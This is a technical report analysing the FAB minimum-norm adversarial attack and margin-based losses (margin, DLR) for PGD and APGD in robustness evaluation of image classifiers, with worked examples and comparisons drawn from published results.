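Once a run finds an adversarial example within the budget $\varepsilon$, the code drops that image and does not try the rest of the nine targets. This shortcut makes sense for AutoAttack, which reports robust accuracy at a single budget. But a skipped target might have led to a closer adversarial example, so a full robust-accuracy curve drawn from the recorded distances would overstate robustness at budgets below $\varepsilon$. The code applies the same shortcut between restarts of untargeted FAB.

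### Targeted against untargeted FAB

In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein ran both versions on models from recently published defences, using five restarts for untargeted FAB and nine target classes for targeted FAB. They report that the targeted version gave the lower robust accuracy in 29 of 32 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the opposite happened on MNIST.

The count is correct, but all 32 cases are CIFAR-10 models. The two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet models have no untargeted result because untargeted FAB took too much computation to run on them. The FAB paper repeats the claim for all three datasets and cites the same evaluation. For datasets with many classes, the published results show that targeted FAB is computationally practical, but not that it is stronger than untargeted FAB.

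| Dataset | Models with both results | Targeted lower | Equal | Untargeted lower | Median change from targeting (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 29 | 2 | 1 | −0.34 |
| MNIST | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | +1.14 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 differences are small. Targeting lowered robust accuracy by more than one point on only seven models. The largest drop, from 47.18% to 42.47%, was on a model by Ding and colleagues. On five of the seven, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to more than 23 points below the originally reported figure. The local rule seems to fall furthest behind targeting on networks whose original evaluations also overestimated their robustness. One of the two ties is uninformative because neither version of FAB found an adversarial example for that model.

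The CIFAR-10 results can't show that the highest-scoring classes are better targets than the class with the nearest linearised boundary. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, and targeted FAB attacked all of them unless it succeeded sooner, so ranking them by score decided little more than the order. The experiment really compares choosing a class at each step from a local estimate with trying every class. Trying every class did better, but usually by only a few tenths of a point, so the local estimate did fairly well.

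MNIST also has nine wrong classes, so targeted FAB's worse result there did not come from leaving any out. A more likely reason is the choice of starting points. In Croce's code, the first run of untargeted FAB starts from the original image, and each restart begins at a random point nearby. The targeted version makes one run per class by default, and all nine start from the original image. If the experiment used that default, untargeted FAB tried more starting points but fewer classes.

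Results in the FAB paper suggest that starting points matter much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained against $l_\infty$ attacks, untargeted FAB left a robust accuracy of 91.2% at a budget of 0.3 with one start, 89.2% with ten and 88.5% with 100. At 0.35 the figures were 48.7%, 32.0% and 23.8%. On a CIFAR-10 model trained in a similar way, they were 23.8%, 23.5% and 23.3% at 8/255. Using ten starts instead of one on MNIST lowered robust accuracy at 0.3 by two percentage points, which is about how much untargeted FAB beat targeted FAB by (1.94 points) on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model in the AutoAttack comparison.

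The two versions also had different budgets. At 100 iterations per run, untargeted FAB could make 500 iterations per image and targeted FAB could make 900. But untargeted FAB could use more backward passes, with 5,000 in the PyTorch code compared with 900 for targeted FAB. A cleaner test would give both versions the same starting points and number of iterations. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from targeting classes that the local rule passes over and how much comes from making more runs.

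Fixed-budget attacks have a similar problem. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe targeted APGD as very effective but computationally demanding. They report that an untargeted variant, which follows the cross-entropy loss in its opening phase, is almost as effective and needs less computation. That result is for APGD, and FAB may respond differently to a change in its opening phase.

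### Using the distance once, at the start

With 100 or 1,000 classes, nine targets leave out most of the wrong classes, so the choice of targets matters. MALT, a method by Melamed and colleagues, combines FAB's rule with fixed targets. It takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, computes the ratio of score difference to gradient size for each at the original image, and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. This needs 100 extra backward passes in total, whereas untargeted FAB on ImageNet makes 1,000 at every iteration.

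They proved that the ratio identifies the nearest class for a linear classifier, although the printed formula lacks an absolute value and, read literally, would select the farthest. The proof is for $l_2$ distance, but their experiments used $l_\infty$ budgets, for which the dual norm is $l_1$. This change of norm could change the order of the classes, as in the three-class example.

MALT chose the target classes, and APGD attacked them using a targeted score-difference objective. This combination reached a lower robust accuracy than the full AutoAttack on eight of nine models and tied on the other. The largest difference was 0.07 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (seven of 10,000 images) and 0.06 on ImageNet (three of 5,000). In two of the ImageNet successes, the classes MALT targeted ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks had never tried them. Such images are rare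 on these models, so ranking by score misses very little.

The distance is still a better guide than the score to which target will work. On a Swin-L ImageNet model, a larger share of successful attacks targeted the first-ranked class when MALT ranked the classes than when they were ranked by score. Robust accuracy stayed at 59.84% when MALT's search was widened from 100 candidates to all 1,000 classes. When Melamed and colleagues kept MALT's targeting but replaced APGD with targeted FAB on the same model, robust accuracy was 60.64%, so FAB's slightly weaker result must come from something other than the choice of classes.

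A ranking made at the original image is useful only if the gradients stay similar on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues tested this on one CIFAR-100 model and one ImageNet model. They moved each test image in 100 small steps and compared the gradients along the way. In random directions, the gradient hardly changed. In adversarial directions, it changed little from one step to the next, but the small changes accumulated. They also proved that certain two-layer networks are nearly linear in directions perpendicular to the training data, but those networks have a single output, so the proof doesn't directly cover rankings of many classes.

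On the image where the 52nd-ranked class succeeded, they found that the scores changed less linearly than on their other examples. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, but left the question for later work. If this is true, the estimated distances are least reliable where they would be most useful, on the images that determine the last few tenths of a point in robust accuracy. Because FAB chooses the class repeatedly, it could then correct an early mistake, but only if its earlier steps haven't led it away from the nearest error.

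## How does FAB turn a score difference into a small perturbation?

FAB uses the same estimated distance to choose a wrong class and to set how far it moves, so unlike PGD, it needs no step size. A linearised boundary is only reliable near the point where FAB computed it, so FAB repeats the calculation many times. Each time it finds a misclassified image, it moves part of the way back to the original image and looks for a closer one.

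### Projecting inside the box

Let $s$ be the score difference for the chosen class at the current point $x^{(k)}$, and $w$ its gradient. FAB looks for the nearest point that lies both on the hyperplane and in the box:

$$P(x^{(k)}) = \arg\min_{z} \|z - x^{(k)}\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad s + \langle w, z - x^{(k)} \rangle = 0, \quad 0 \le z_i \le 1.$$

If the box constraint doesn't affect the solution, the perturbation has a simple form in each norm. In $l_2$, every pixel changes in proportion to its gradient entry, by $-s\,w_i / \|w\|_2^2$. In $l_\infty$, every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount, $|s| / \|w\|_1$. In $l_1$, only the pixel with the largest gradient entry changes.

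The box limits the change in pixel $i$ to $m_i$, which is $1 - x_i^{(k)}$ if the pixel's value must increase and $x_i^{(k)}$ if it must decrease. The size of the change is $\min(\lambda, m_i)$ in $l_\infty$ and $\min(\lambda |w_i|, m_i)$ in $l_2$, where the same $\lambda$ is used for every pixel and makes the total effect on the score difference equal to $|s|$. This total grows with $\lambda$ and bends wherever a pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the bends and searching among them gives $\lambda$ in time proportional to $d \log d$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the search in Torchattacks takes 12 rounds of bisection. In $l_1$, pixels move to their limits one at a time, starting with those that have the largest gradient entries, until the point reaches the hyperplane.

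A simpler method ignores the box, projects onto the hyperplane and then clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the pixels are at 0.9 and 0.2, the score difference is $-0.5$ and its gradient is $(2,1)$. The $l_2$ projection without the box is $(1.1, 0.3)$, which clips to $(1.0, 0.3)$ and leaves a score difference of $-0.2$. Each repetition closes only a fifth of the remaining gap, because the other four fifths would have to come from raising the first pixel, which is already at 1. The exact projection reaches $(1.0, 0.5)$, where the score difference is zero, in one step.

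If the hyperplane doesn't intersect the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane. When the score difference is negative, FAB sets each pixel with a positive gradient entry to 1 and each pixel with a negative entry to 0, and leaves pixels with a zero entry unchanged. This happened in the earlier three-class example that started at $(0.5, 0)$, where FAB raised the first pixel to 1. This fallback can change a real image drastically, because nearly every pixel may have a non-zero gradient entry and would then become fully dark or fully bright.

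### Pulling the search towards the original

Repeated projection finds an error, but nothing in it keeps the search near the original image $x$. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, and after several steps in slightly different directions the total change can be much larger than necessary. FAB therefore projects the original image onto the same hyperplane as well. The result, $P(x)$, is the point on the hyperplane and in the box that would be the best adversarial example if the linear approximation were exact. Croce and Hein combine the two projections with a weight $\alpha$:

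$$x^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x^{(k)}) + \alpha\,P(x).$$

If both projections lie on the hyperplane and in the box, so does every point on the segment between them. Biasing the step towards the original input therefore doesn't move the search off the estimated boundary.

The weight depends on how far each starting point is from the hyperplane. With $\delta = P(x^{(k)}) - x^{(k)}$ and $\delta_{\text{orig}} = P(x) - x$,

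$$\alpha = \min\left\{ \frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|\delta\|_p + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max} \right\}.$$

When the current point $x^{(k)}$ is close to the boundary, $\alpha$ is small and FAB stays near $x^{(k)}$. The cap $\alpha_{\max}$, usually 0.1, limits the pull toward $x$ because FAB computes the hyperplane at $x^{(k)}$, and the hyperplane may approximate the boundary poorly around $x$.

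The cap applies whenever the current point is at least a ninth as far from the hyperplane as the original is, which is common while FAB is still approaching the boundary. After finding an error, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original. From a point exactly on a flat boundary, this gives $\alpha = 0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$, so on a nearly flat boundary the cap rarely matters after the first error.

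Croce's (2019) FAB implementation for the AdverTorch library, *fast_adaptive_boundary.py*, computes the weight $\alpha$ for each image in a batch but then mistakenly applies the first image's value to all of them. An image's result can therefore depend on which image comes first in its batch. The effect is limited because $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.1 and any value keeps the combined point on the hyperplane. Croce's AutoAttack code and the Torchattacks implementation both give each image its own weight.

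### Overshooting and stepping back

A point exactly on the hyperplane may still be just short of the real boundary. FAB therefore lengthens both moves by a factor $\eta$, usually 1.05, and clips the result to the box:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big( (1-\alpha)\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\delta\big) + \alpha\big(x + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\big) \Big).$$

Croce and Hein added this extrapolation because they found it helped the attack cross the boundary sooner. Their pseudocode leaves out a subtraction, so it sets $\delta$ to the projected point itself. The definition in their text is correct, and both this report and the PyTorch versions use it.

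After each step, FAB checks the predicted class. If it is wrong, FAB keeps the point as its best result so far, provided it is closer to the original than any earlier error. It then shrinks the perturbation:

$$x^{(k+1)} \leftarrow x + \beta\,\big(x^{(k+1)} - x\big), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

This usually puts the point back on the correctly classified side, close to the boundary, and the next iteration computes a new hyperplane there. If the point is still misclassified, the next projection approaches the boundary from the other side. FAB therefore follows the boundary while moving closer to the original image, instead of stopping at the first crossing.

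### Two iterations by hand

The third class of the running example illustrates all these steps when both pixels start at 0. Its score difference is $3x_1 - 2$, where $x_1$ is the first pixel, so its boundary is the line $x_1 = 2/3$ and the smallest $l_2$ perturbation that reaches it is $(0.667, 0)$. This boundary stays closer in $l_2$ than the runner-up's throughout, so FAB never switches class.

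In the first iteration, the current point is the original image, so the two projections coincide and $\alpha$ has no effect. FAB moves 1.05 times the distance to the hyperplane, to $1.05 \times 0.667 = 0.70$. The score difference there is 0.1, so the classifier misclassifies the point, and FAB records a distance of 0.70. The backward step moves the point to 0.63, where the score difference is $-0.11$ and the classifier is correct again.

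The second iteration starts 0.0367 from the hyperplane, while the original is 0.667 from it. The weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{0.0367}{0.0367 + 0.6667} \approx 0.052,$$

and FAB lands at

$$0.948\,(0.63 + 1.05 \times 0.0367) + 0.052\,(1.05 \times 0.6667) \approx 0.670.$$

The excess over the smallest perturbation has fallen from 5% to about 0.5%. A third iteration doesn't reduce it further.

| Iteration | Starts at | Distance to hyperplane | $\alpha$ | Lands at | Steps back to |
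|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6667 | 0.100 | 0.7000 | 0.6300 |
| 2 | 0.6300 | 0.0367 | 0.052 | 0.6701 | 0.6031 |
| 3 | 0.6031 | 0.0635 | 0.087 | 0.6725 | 0.6052 |

The third result is slightly worse than the second because the overshoot grows with the length of the step. The second iteration landed closer to the boundary, so its backward step ended farther from the boundary on the other side, and the third iteration had to take a longer step. Further iterations settle at about 0.6723. FAB returns the best point it has seen, 0.6701, but on this model more iterations from the same start would not remove the last 0.5%.

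### The final search

FAB removes this excess by searching the line segment between the original, $x$, and its best adversarial example, $x_{\text{out}}$. Suppose the classifier assigns $x_{\text{out}}$ to class $l$, and let $g(t)$ be the score difference $z_l - z_c$ at the point $x + t(x_{\text{out}} - x)$. Then $g(0)$ is negative, because $x$ is correctly classified as $c$, and $g(1)$ is positive. If the scores are continuous, $g$ must be zero somewhere in between, at a point closer to $x$ than $x_{\text{out}}$ is.

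To estimate where, FAB draws a straight line through the two known values, a secant:

$$g(t) \approx g(0) + t\,\big(g(1) - g(0)\big).$$

This line reaches zero at $t^* = -g(0) / (g(1) - g(0))$, which corresponds to the point

$$x_{\text{temp}} = x_{\text{out}} - \frac{g(1)}{g(1) - g(0)}\,(x_{\text{out}} - x).$$

In the example, $g(0) = -2$ and $g(1) \approx 0.0104$, so the fraction is 0.0052. Removing that share of the perturbation reduces it from 0.6701 to 0.6667, which is exactly at the boundary.

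In a neural network $g$ is not a straight line, so FAB repeats the step three times. If the score difference at the new point is positive, the point replaces $x_{\text{out}}$, and if it is negative, the point replaces the original as the other end of the segment. The search therefore never returns a worse example than it started with, but it may fail to improve on it. If $g$ curves upwards along the segment, the secant reaches zero before $g$ does, so every new point is correctly classified and $x_{\text{out}}$ never moves.

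Both of Croce and Hein's formulas for this step have a plus sign in the denominator, which adds the two end values instead of subtracting them. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the formula is meant to be exact for a linear classifier, but with the plus sign it would move the example from 0.670 to 0.674, away from the original image. Implementations of FAB should use the difference.

The PyTorch versions of FAB omit the final search, so readers can't tell from them which sign Croce and Hein used in their experiments. Omitting the search makes little difference on a flat boundary. It would change an evaluation at a single budget only for images whose nearest error lies just inside the budget while FAB's best result lies just outside it.

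In an early version of the paper, Croce and Hein tried running the search after every new adversarial example instead of once at the end. This took more time and generally didn't improve the results much. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, ten restarts of 150 iterations left a robust accuracy of 45.28%, and the extra searches lowered it to 45.09%.

### Random restarts

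Everything so far is deterministic, so running FAB again from the original image would give the same answer. Each restart therefore begins at a random point, whose distance from the original is half the smallest perturbation found so far. If FAB hasn't yet found an error, it uses half of a preset value $\varepsilon$ instead. More precisely, the radius is

$$\frac{1}{2}\min\{u, \varepsilon\},$$

where $u$ is the distance of the best adversarial example. In the two-pixel example, a restart would begin about 0.335 from the original, so it would start on the correctly classified side but approach the boundary from a different direction.

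Croce and Hein say that $\varepsilon$ rarely matters because the first run usually finds a small enough perturbation. For $l_\infty$ attacks on adversarially trained models, they set it to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack uses the evaluation budget as $\varepsilon$ and always starts its random runs at half that distance. The formula gives the same distance, because AutoAttack restarts FAB only on images for which it has found no error within the budget.

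### Settings and cost

| Setting | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cap on the pull, $\alpha_{\max}$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Overshoot, $\eta$ | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Backward step, $\beta$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Iterations per run | 100 | 100 (300 for $l_1$) |

These are the settings from Croce and Hein's experiments. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with far fewer classes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 values for the first three settings are also the defaults in all three PyTorch versions. FAB does have parameters to set, but the same values worked for all three norms and for both normally and adversarially trained models. The one large change is the overshoot on Restricted ImageNet, where $\eta = 1.3$. If the boundary is flat, the first step goes 30% too far, and the backward step still leaves the point 17% beyond the boundary, so the next iteration has to approach it from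 the far side.

Each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The first forward pass computes the scores at the current point, the backward pass computes their gradients, and the second forward pass checks the class after the step. Croce and Hein estimate the total as

$$N_{\text{iter}} \times N_{\text{restarts}} \times (2 \text{ forward} + 1 \text{ backward}),$$

where the first run counts as a restart, plus three forward passes for the final search. A single run of 100 iterations thus takes 203 forward and 100 backward passes, assuming that one backward pass gives the gradients for every class. The projections cost much less than the passes through the network, except when the network is very shallow, because their cost depends only on the size of the image.

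The AdverTorch code needs more passes because it runs a third forward pass to recompute scores it already has, in addition to a separate backward pass for each class. Croce and Hein nevertheless describe it as an optimised implementation.

Rescaling the scores doesn't affect FAB as the paper describes it, because the hyperplane stays where it was. But the $l_2$ and $l_1$ projections in AdverTorch and Torchattacks leave a pixel unchanged if its gradient entry is smaller than $10^{-8}$, so these versions of FAB wouldn't move at all on a model whose score gradients were all that small.

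### What FAB adds to DeepFool

FAB took the idea of stepping to the nearest linearised boundary from DeepFool. As Croce and Hein describe it, DeepFool ignores the box constraint when projecting and clips afterwards. It has no pull towards the original and stops at the first error, so it has no backward step, final search or restarts. In the two-pixel example, with the same 5% overshoot, it would stop at 0.70. This simpler procedure makes DeepFool much faster than FAB, and Croce and Hein acknowledge that it was mainly meant to find an adversarial example of average quality quickly.

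The pull has no visible effect in that example because every point lies on one line. It does have an effect if FAB starts at $(0.3, 0.15)$, as it could on a restart. The second pixel doesn't affect the score difference, so its change of 0.15 only makes the perturbation larger. An attack that stopped at the first error would keep all of that change. With the backward step alone, each success reduces it by 10%, leaving 35% after ten successes. Adding the pull leaves about 14%.

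After 100 iterations on a flat boundary, both versions would have removed practically all of the sideways movement. If the pull still helps in a full run, it is probably because real boundaries curve. The gradient then changes from point to point, so each step can add more sideways movement that the attack has to remove.

Croce and Hein tested the additions with $l_\infty$ attacks on two models, the adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues and a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. They plotted robust accuracy against the budget for DeepFool and five versions of FAB:

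- with the pull but no backward step
- with the backward step but no pull ($\alpha_{\max} = 0$), from one start
- the same version without the pull, with 100 restarts
- the full attack from one start
- the full attack with 100 restarts.

The version with no backward step was stronger than DeepFool. Among the versions with a backward step, those with a pull ($\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$) did better than those without one. Croce and Hein conclude that each addition improves the attack.

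The comparison supports this for the pull, the backward step and the restarts, at least on these two models and in this norm. It doesn't isolate the effect of the exact projection or the final search, because no two versions differ only in one of those. The version with no backward step may therefore beat DeepFool partly because of the exact projection, not only because of the pull.

Robust accuracy on the same two models shows how much the additions achieve together.

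| Model | Budget | DeepFool | FAB, one start | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| | 0.325 | 92.5% | 86.2% | 81.3% |
| | 0.35 | 89.8% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 1/255 | 62.6% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| | 2/255 | 37.3% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| | 3/255 | 19.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from changes within a single run. At a budget of 2/255, these changes lower robust accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, and 100 restarts lower it by only another 2.2. On MNIST at a budget of 0.35, the changes lower it by 41.1 points and the restarts by another 24.9.

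Stopping at the first error left DeepFool with much larger perturbations than FAB on the MNIST model. Its $l_\infty$ perturbations averaged 0.508, more than is needed to turn any image solid grey, while FAB's averaged 0.326. In $l_2$, DeepFool averaged 4.95 and FAB 1.12. Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the two sets of images may differ, but the more than fourfold difference in $l_2$ is too large for that alone to explain. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, the $l_2$ averages were much closer, at 0.28 for DeepFool and 0.21 for FAB.

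## How do margin losses perform inside fixed-budget attacks?

FAB builds its whole search around score differences, but PGD can follow one too. The attacker keeps the starting point, the step size and the projection, and replaces the cross-entropy loss with

$$M(x,c) = \max_{l \ne c} z_l(x) - z_c(x).$$

This margin loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Papers often call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, although it omits their distance term and cut-off. At each step, PGD finds the wrong class $l$ with the highest score and follows the gradient of $z_l - z_c$, so $l$ can change between steps.

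The margin loss also ranks images in a more useful order. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend "consistent" losses, for which a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent when there are three or more classes. Suppose a model assigns the true class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each on one image, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 on another. The first image has the higher loss (1.08 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy loss could therefore end on a correctly classified image when the allowed region contains a misclassified one. This can't happen with the margin loss. The problem affects attacks less if they check the prediction at every step, because they can keep a misclassified image they find along the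 way.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the margin loss too, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. They proposed dividing the margin by another score difference. If $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ are the classes in order of decreasing score, the difference-of-logits ratio is

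$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,c) = -\frac{z_c - \max_{l \ne c} z_l}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, if the first class is the true one, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give $-1/2$, and so do scores of 1000, 800 and 600. The ratio lies between $-1$ and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when the classifier is wrong. The formula needs a third class, so it can't be used on a two-class task such as the ballot bubbles.

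The targeted version replaces the best wrong class with a chosen class $t$ and changes the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,c) = -\frac{z_c - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

If the denominator stayed the same and $t$ had the third-highest score, the numerator and denominator would be equal. The loss would then be $-1$ everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth scores prevents this but requires at least four classes.

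The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image with runner-up $l$ and third-placed class $m$, let $r = -\mathrm{DLR}$, a number between 0 and 1. Then

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_c - z_m}\Big[\nabla(z_l - z_c) - r\,\nabla(z_m - z_c)\Big].$$

The attack raises the runner-up's score difference and lowers the third class's. Close to the boundary, $r$ is near zero, and the direction is almost the same as for the plain margin. If the runner-up is far behind the true class and almost level with the third, $r$ is near 1. The true class's score then nearly cancels out, and most of the step separates the two wrong classes.

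In the running example, the runner-up's gradient is $(1,1)$, the third class's is $(3,0)$, and $r = 1/2$. The DLR direction is $(1,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(3,0) = (-0.5,\,1)$, so an $l_\infty$ step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. The runner-up's score difference stays at $-1$ and the image comes no closer to the boundary, but the DLR loss rises because the third class's score difference falls. Once the second pixel has risen by 1/3, raising the first pixel increases the loss again, and the attack can still reach the boundary, though it has wasted some of its steps.

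Croce and Hein say the denominator creates a bias towards points where the top two classes nearly tie and the third is well behind, which they say favours a change of decision. Protection against rescaling matters less in PGD, because PGD already discards the gradient's length. In practice, the margin and DLR therefore differ in PGD mostly by this extra term for the third class.

### Three losses on 43 models

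Croce and Hein compared the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on 43 models trained to resist $l_\infty$ attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), each with step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, and also ran APGD. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts.

In APGD, the choice of loss affects how fast the steps shrink and where the search continues, as well as the gradient. APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and reviews its progress at checkpoints, the first three of which come after 22, 41 and 57 iterations in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since that checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, it resumes from the best point so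 far.

The table shows mean robust accuracy over the 43 models. Its PGD results are from the version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD with momentum, step $\varepsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers the average by about 4.5 points, several times as much as replacing PGD with APGD. DLR outperforms the margin loss only in APGD. In a smaller comparison on models trained for $l_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

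Five of the 43 models account for nearly nine tenths of the average gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss in APGD: two by Pang and colleagues, and one each by the groups of Atzmon, Taghanaki, and Zhang and Wang. The gap is largest for a model that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial training, where APGD left a robust accuracy of 85.58% with cross-entropy and less than 0.2% with the margin loss.

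DLR's lead over the margin also comes from five models, this time by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, Kim and Wang, and Wang and Zhang (two models). On the other 38, the margin gave a robust accuracy about 0.6 points lower on average. PGD did best on all five with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, which can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other in a single step. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such steps to an informed random search, and they think these defences probably distort the loss surface so that ordinary gradient steps work badly.

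They nevertheless prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. When they compared the best result for each loss across all the attacks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. With APGD alone, the largest gap was about 27 points, on one of the models by Wang and Zhang. This is a reasonable argument for DLR when an evaluator doesn't know what kind of defence to expect, but it doesn't make DLR the better objective on a typical adversarially trained model.

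### Where cross-entropy is stronger

On at least eight of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked at 8/255, APGD did better with untargeted cross-entropy than with either untargeted score-difference loss, the margin or DLR. Cross-entropy lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues to 44.56%, compared with about 45.6% for the margin and 46.03% for DLR. For the model by Alayrac and colleagues, robust accuracy was 59.86% with cross-entropy, 61.13% with the margin and 62.03% with DLR. The table compares these two models with four of the CIFAR-10 models on which cross-entropy did badly. All its figures are for APGD and are rounded to whole percentages.

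| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alayrac and colleagues | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Wang and Zhang (weaker model) | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79% | 40% | 45% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eight models, cross-entropy beat the margin loss by at most 1.3 points. This advantage is small compared with cross-entropy's largest failures, but it is consistent enough to matter. On the models by Mądry and Alayrac, cross-entropy also did better with every version of PGD.

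The likely reason is that the two score-difference losses focus on the runner-up, while cross-entropy also includes the other wrong classes. Targeted attacks support this explanation. When APGD used targeted DLR against each of the nine wrong classes in turn, it did better than cross-entropy on all eight models, and it reached 56.27% on the model by Alayrac and colleagues. So the score difference was a good objective for these models once the attack tried the right class. Part of the gain may come from more searching, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attacks had five.

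Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted DLR with equal numbers of runs. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 32 CIFAR-10 models, the median reduction was 2.4 points, about seven times the median gain from targeting in FAB. Untargeted FAB already compares the distances to all the boundaries, whereas untargeted DLR uses class scores, so DLR has more to gain from targeting. On MNIST, as with FAB, targeting usually made the attack weaker, with worse results on six of nine models and better results on two.

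Results on newer models are similar. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. With ordinary PGD, the plain margin gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 28 of them. Cross-entropy did better than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models, but better than the margin on only 3. It did much worse than both on an ImageNet model that mixes the outputs of several classifiers, where it left robust accuracy at 67.55%, compared with 61.05% for DLR and 59.79% for the margin.

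### Defences with abnormal scores

Pang and colleagues' defence, on which cross-entropy failed completely, replaces the usual training loss. It gives each class a fixed centre and predicts the class whose centre is closest to the image's features, so each class score is minus a distance. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near $-200$. That gap is far larger than needed for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero in single precision.

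They first divided the scores by a large constant, which had worked against defensive distillation, but this lowered the model's accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then made the attack minimise the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of a wrong class, trying each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

They left open whether PGD with a logit margin could also bring the accuracy close to zero. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it can. At the nearly identical budget of 8/255, their version of the model kept less than 0.2% accuracy under APGD with the margin and 0.53% under PGD with momentum. The two groups' cross-entropy results, 24% and 86%, are hard to reconcile. When a loss is this close to saturation, small differences in implementation may have a large effect.

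Another defence in the same study made the scores numerically unstable by accident. Verma and Swami trained a set of networks to produce the bits of a code word for each class. Their program applied a sigmoid, which squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, then a softmax. The cross-entropy attack added a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% after they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and counted an error at any step as a success. They changed both the loss and the network's output, so the result doesn't show how much the margin contributed.

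Changing the loss helps little when a model's scores jump between nearby images. A defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch many of them on or off. With each of the three losses, their model's robust accuracy under APGD was between 31% and 33%. On another network with this defence, Tramèr and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

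### Choosing the rival class

An untargeted margin attack always pushes towards the runner-up class, so it can miss a lower-scoring class that is easier to reach. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoid this with the minimum-margin attack, from *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. It fixes the rival class $t$ for a whole run, maximises $z_t - z_c$, and repeats the run for other classes.

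They first compared the losses using PGD with 20 steps on adversarially trained networks. The figures are success rates, so higher means stronger.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Untargeted margin | Margin with fixed rivals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% | 49.13% | 51.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 74.55% | 76.52% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.89% | 45.08% | 47.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 78.78% | 81.19% | 82.97% |

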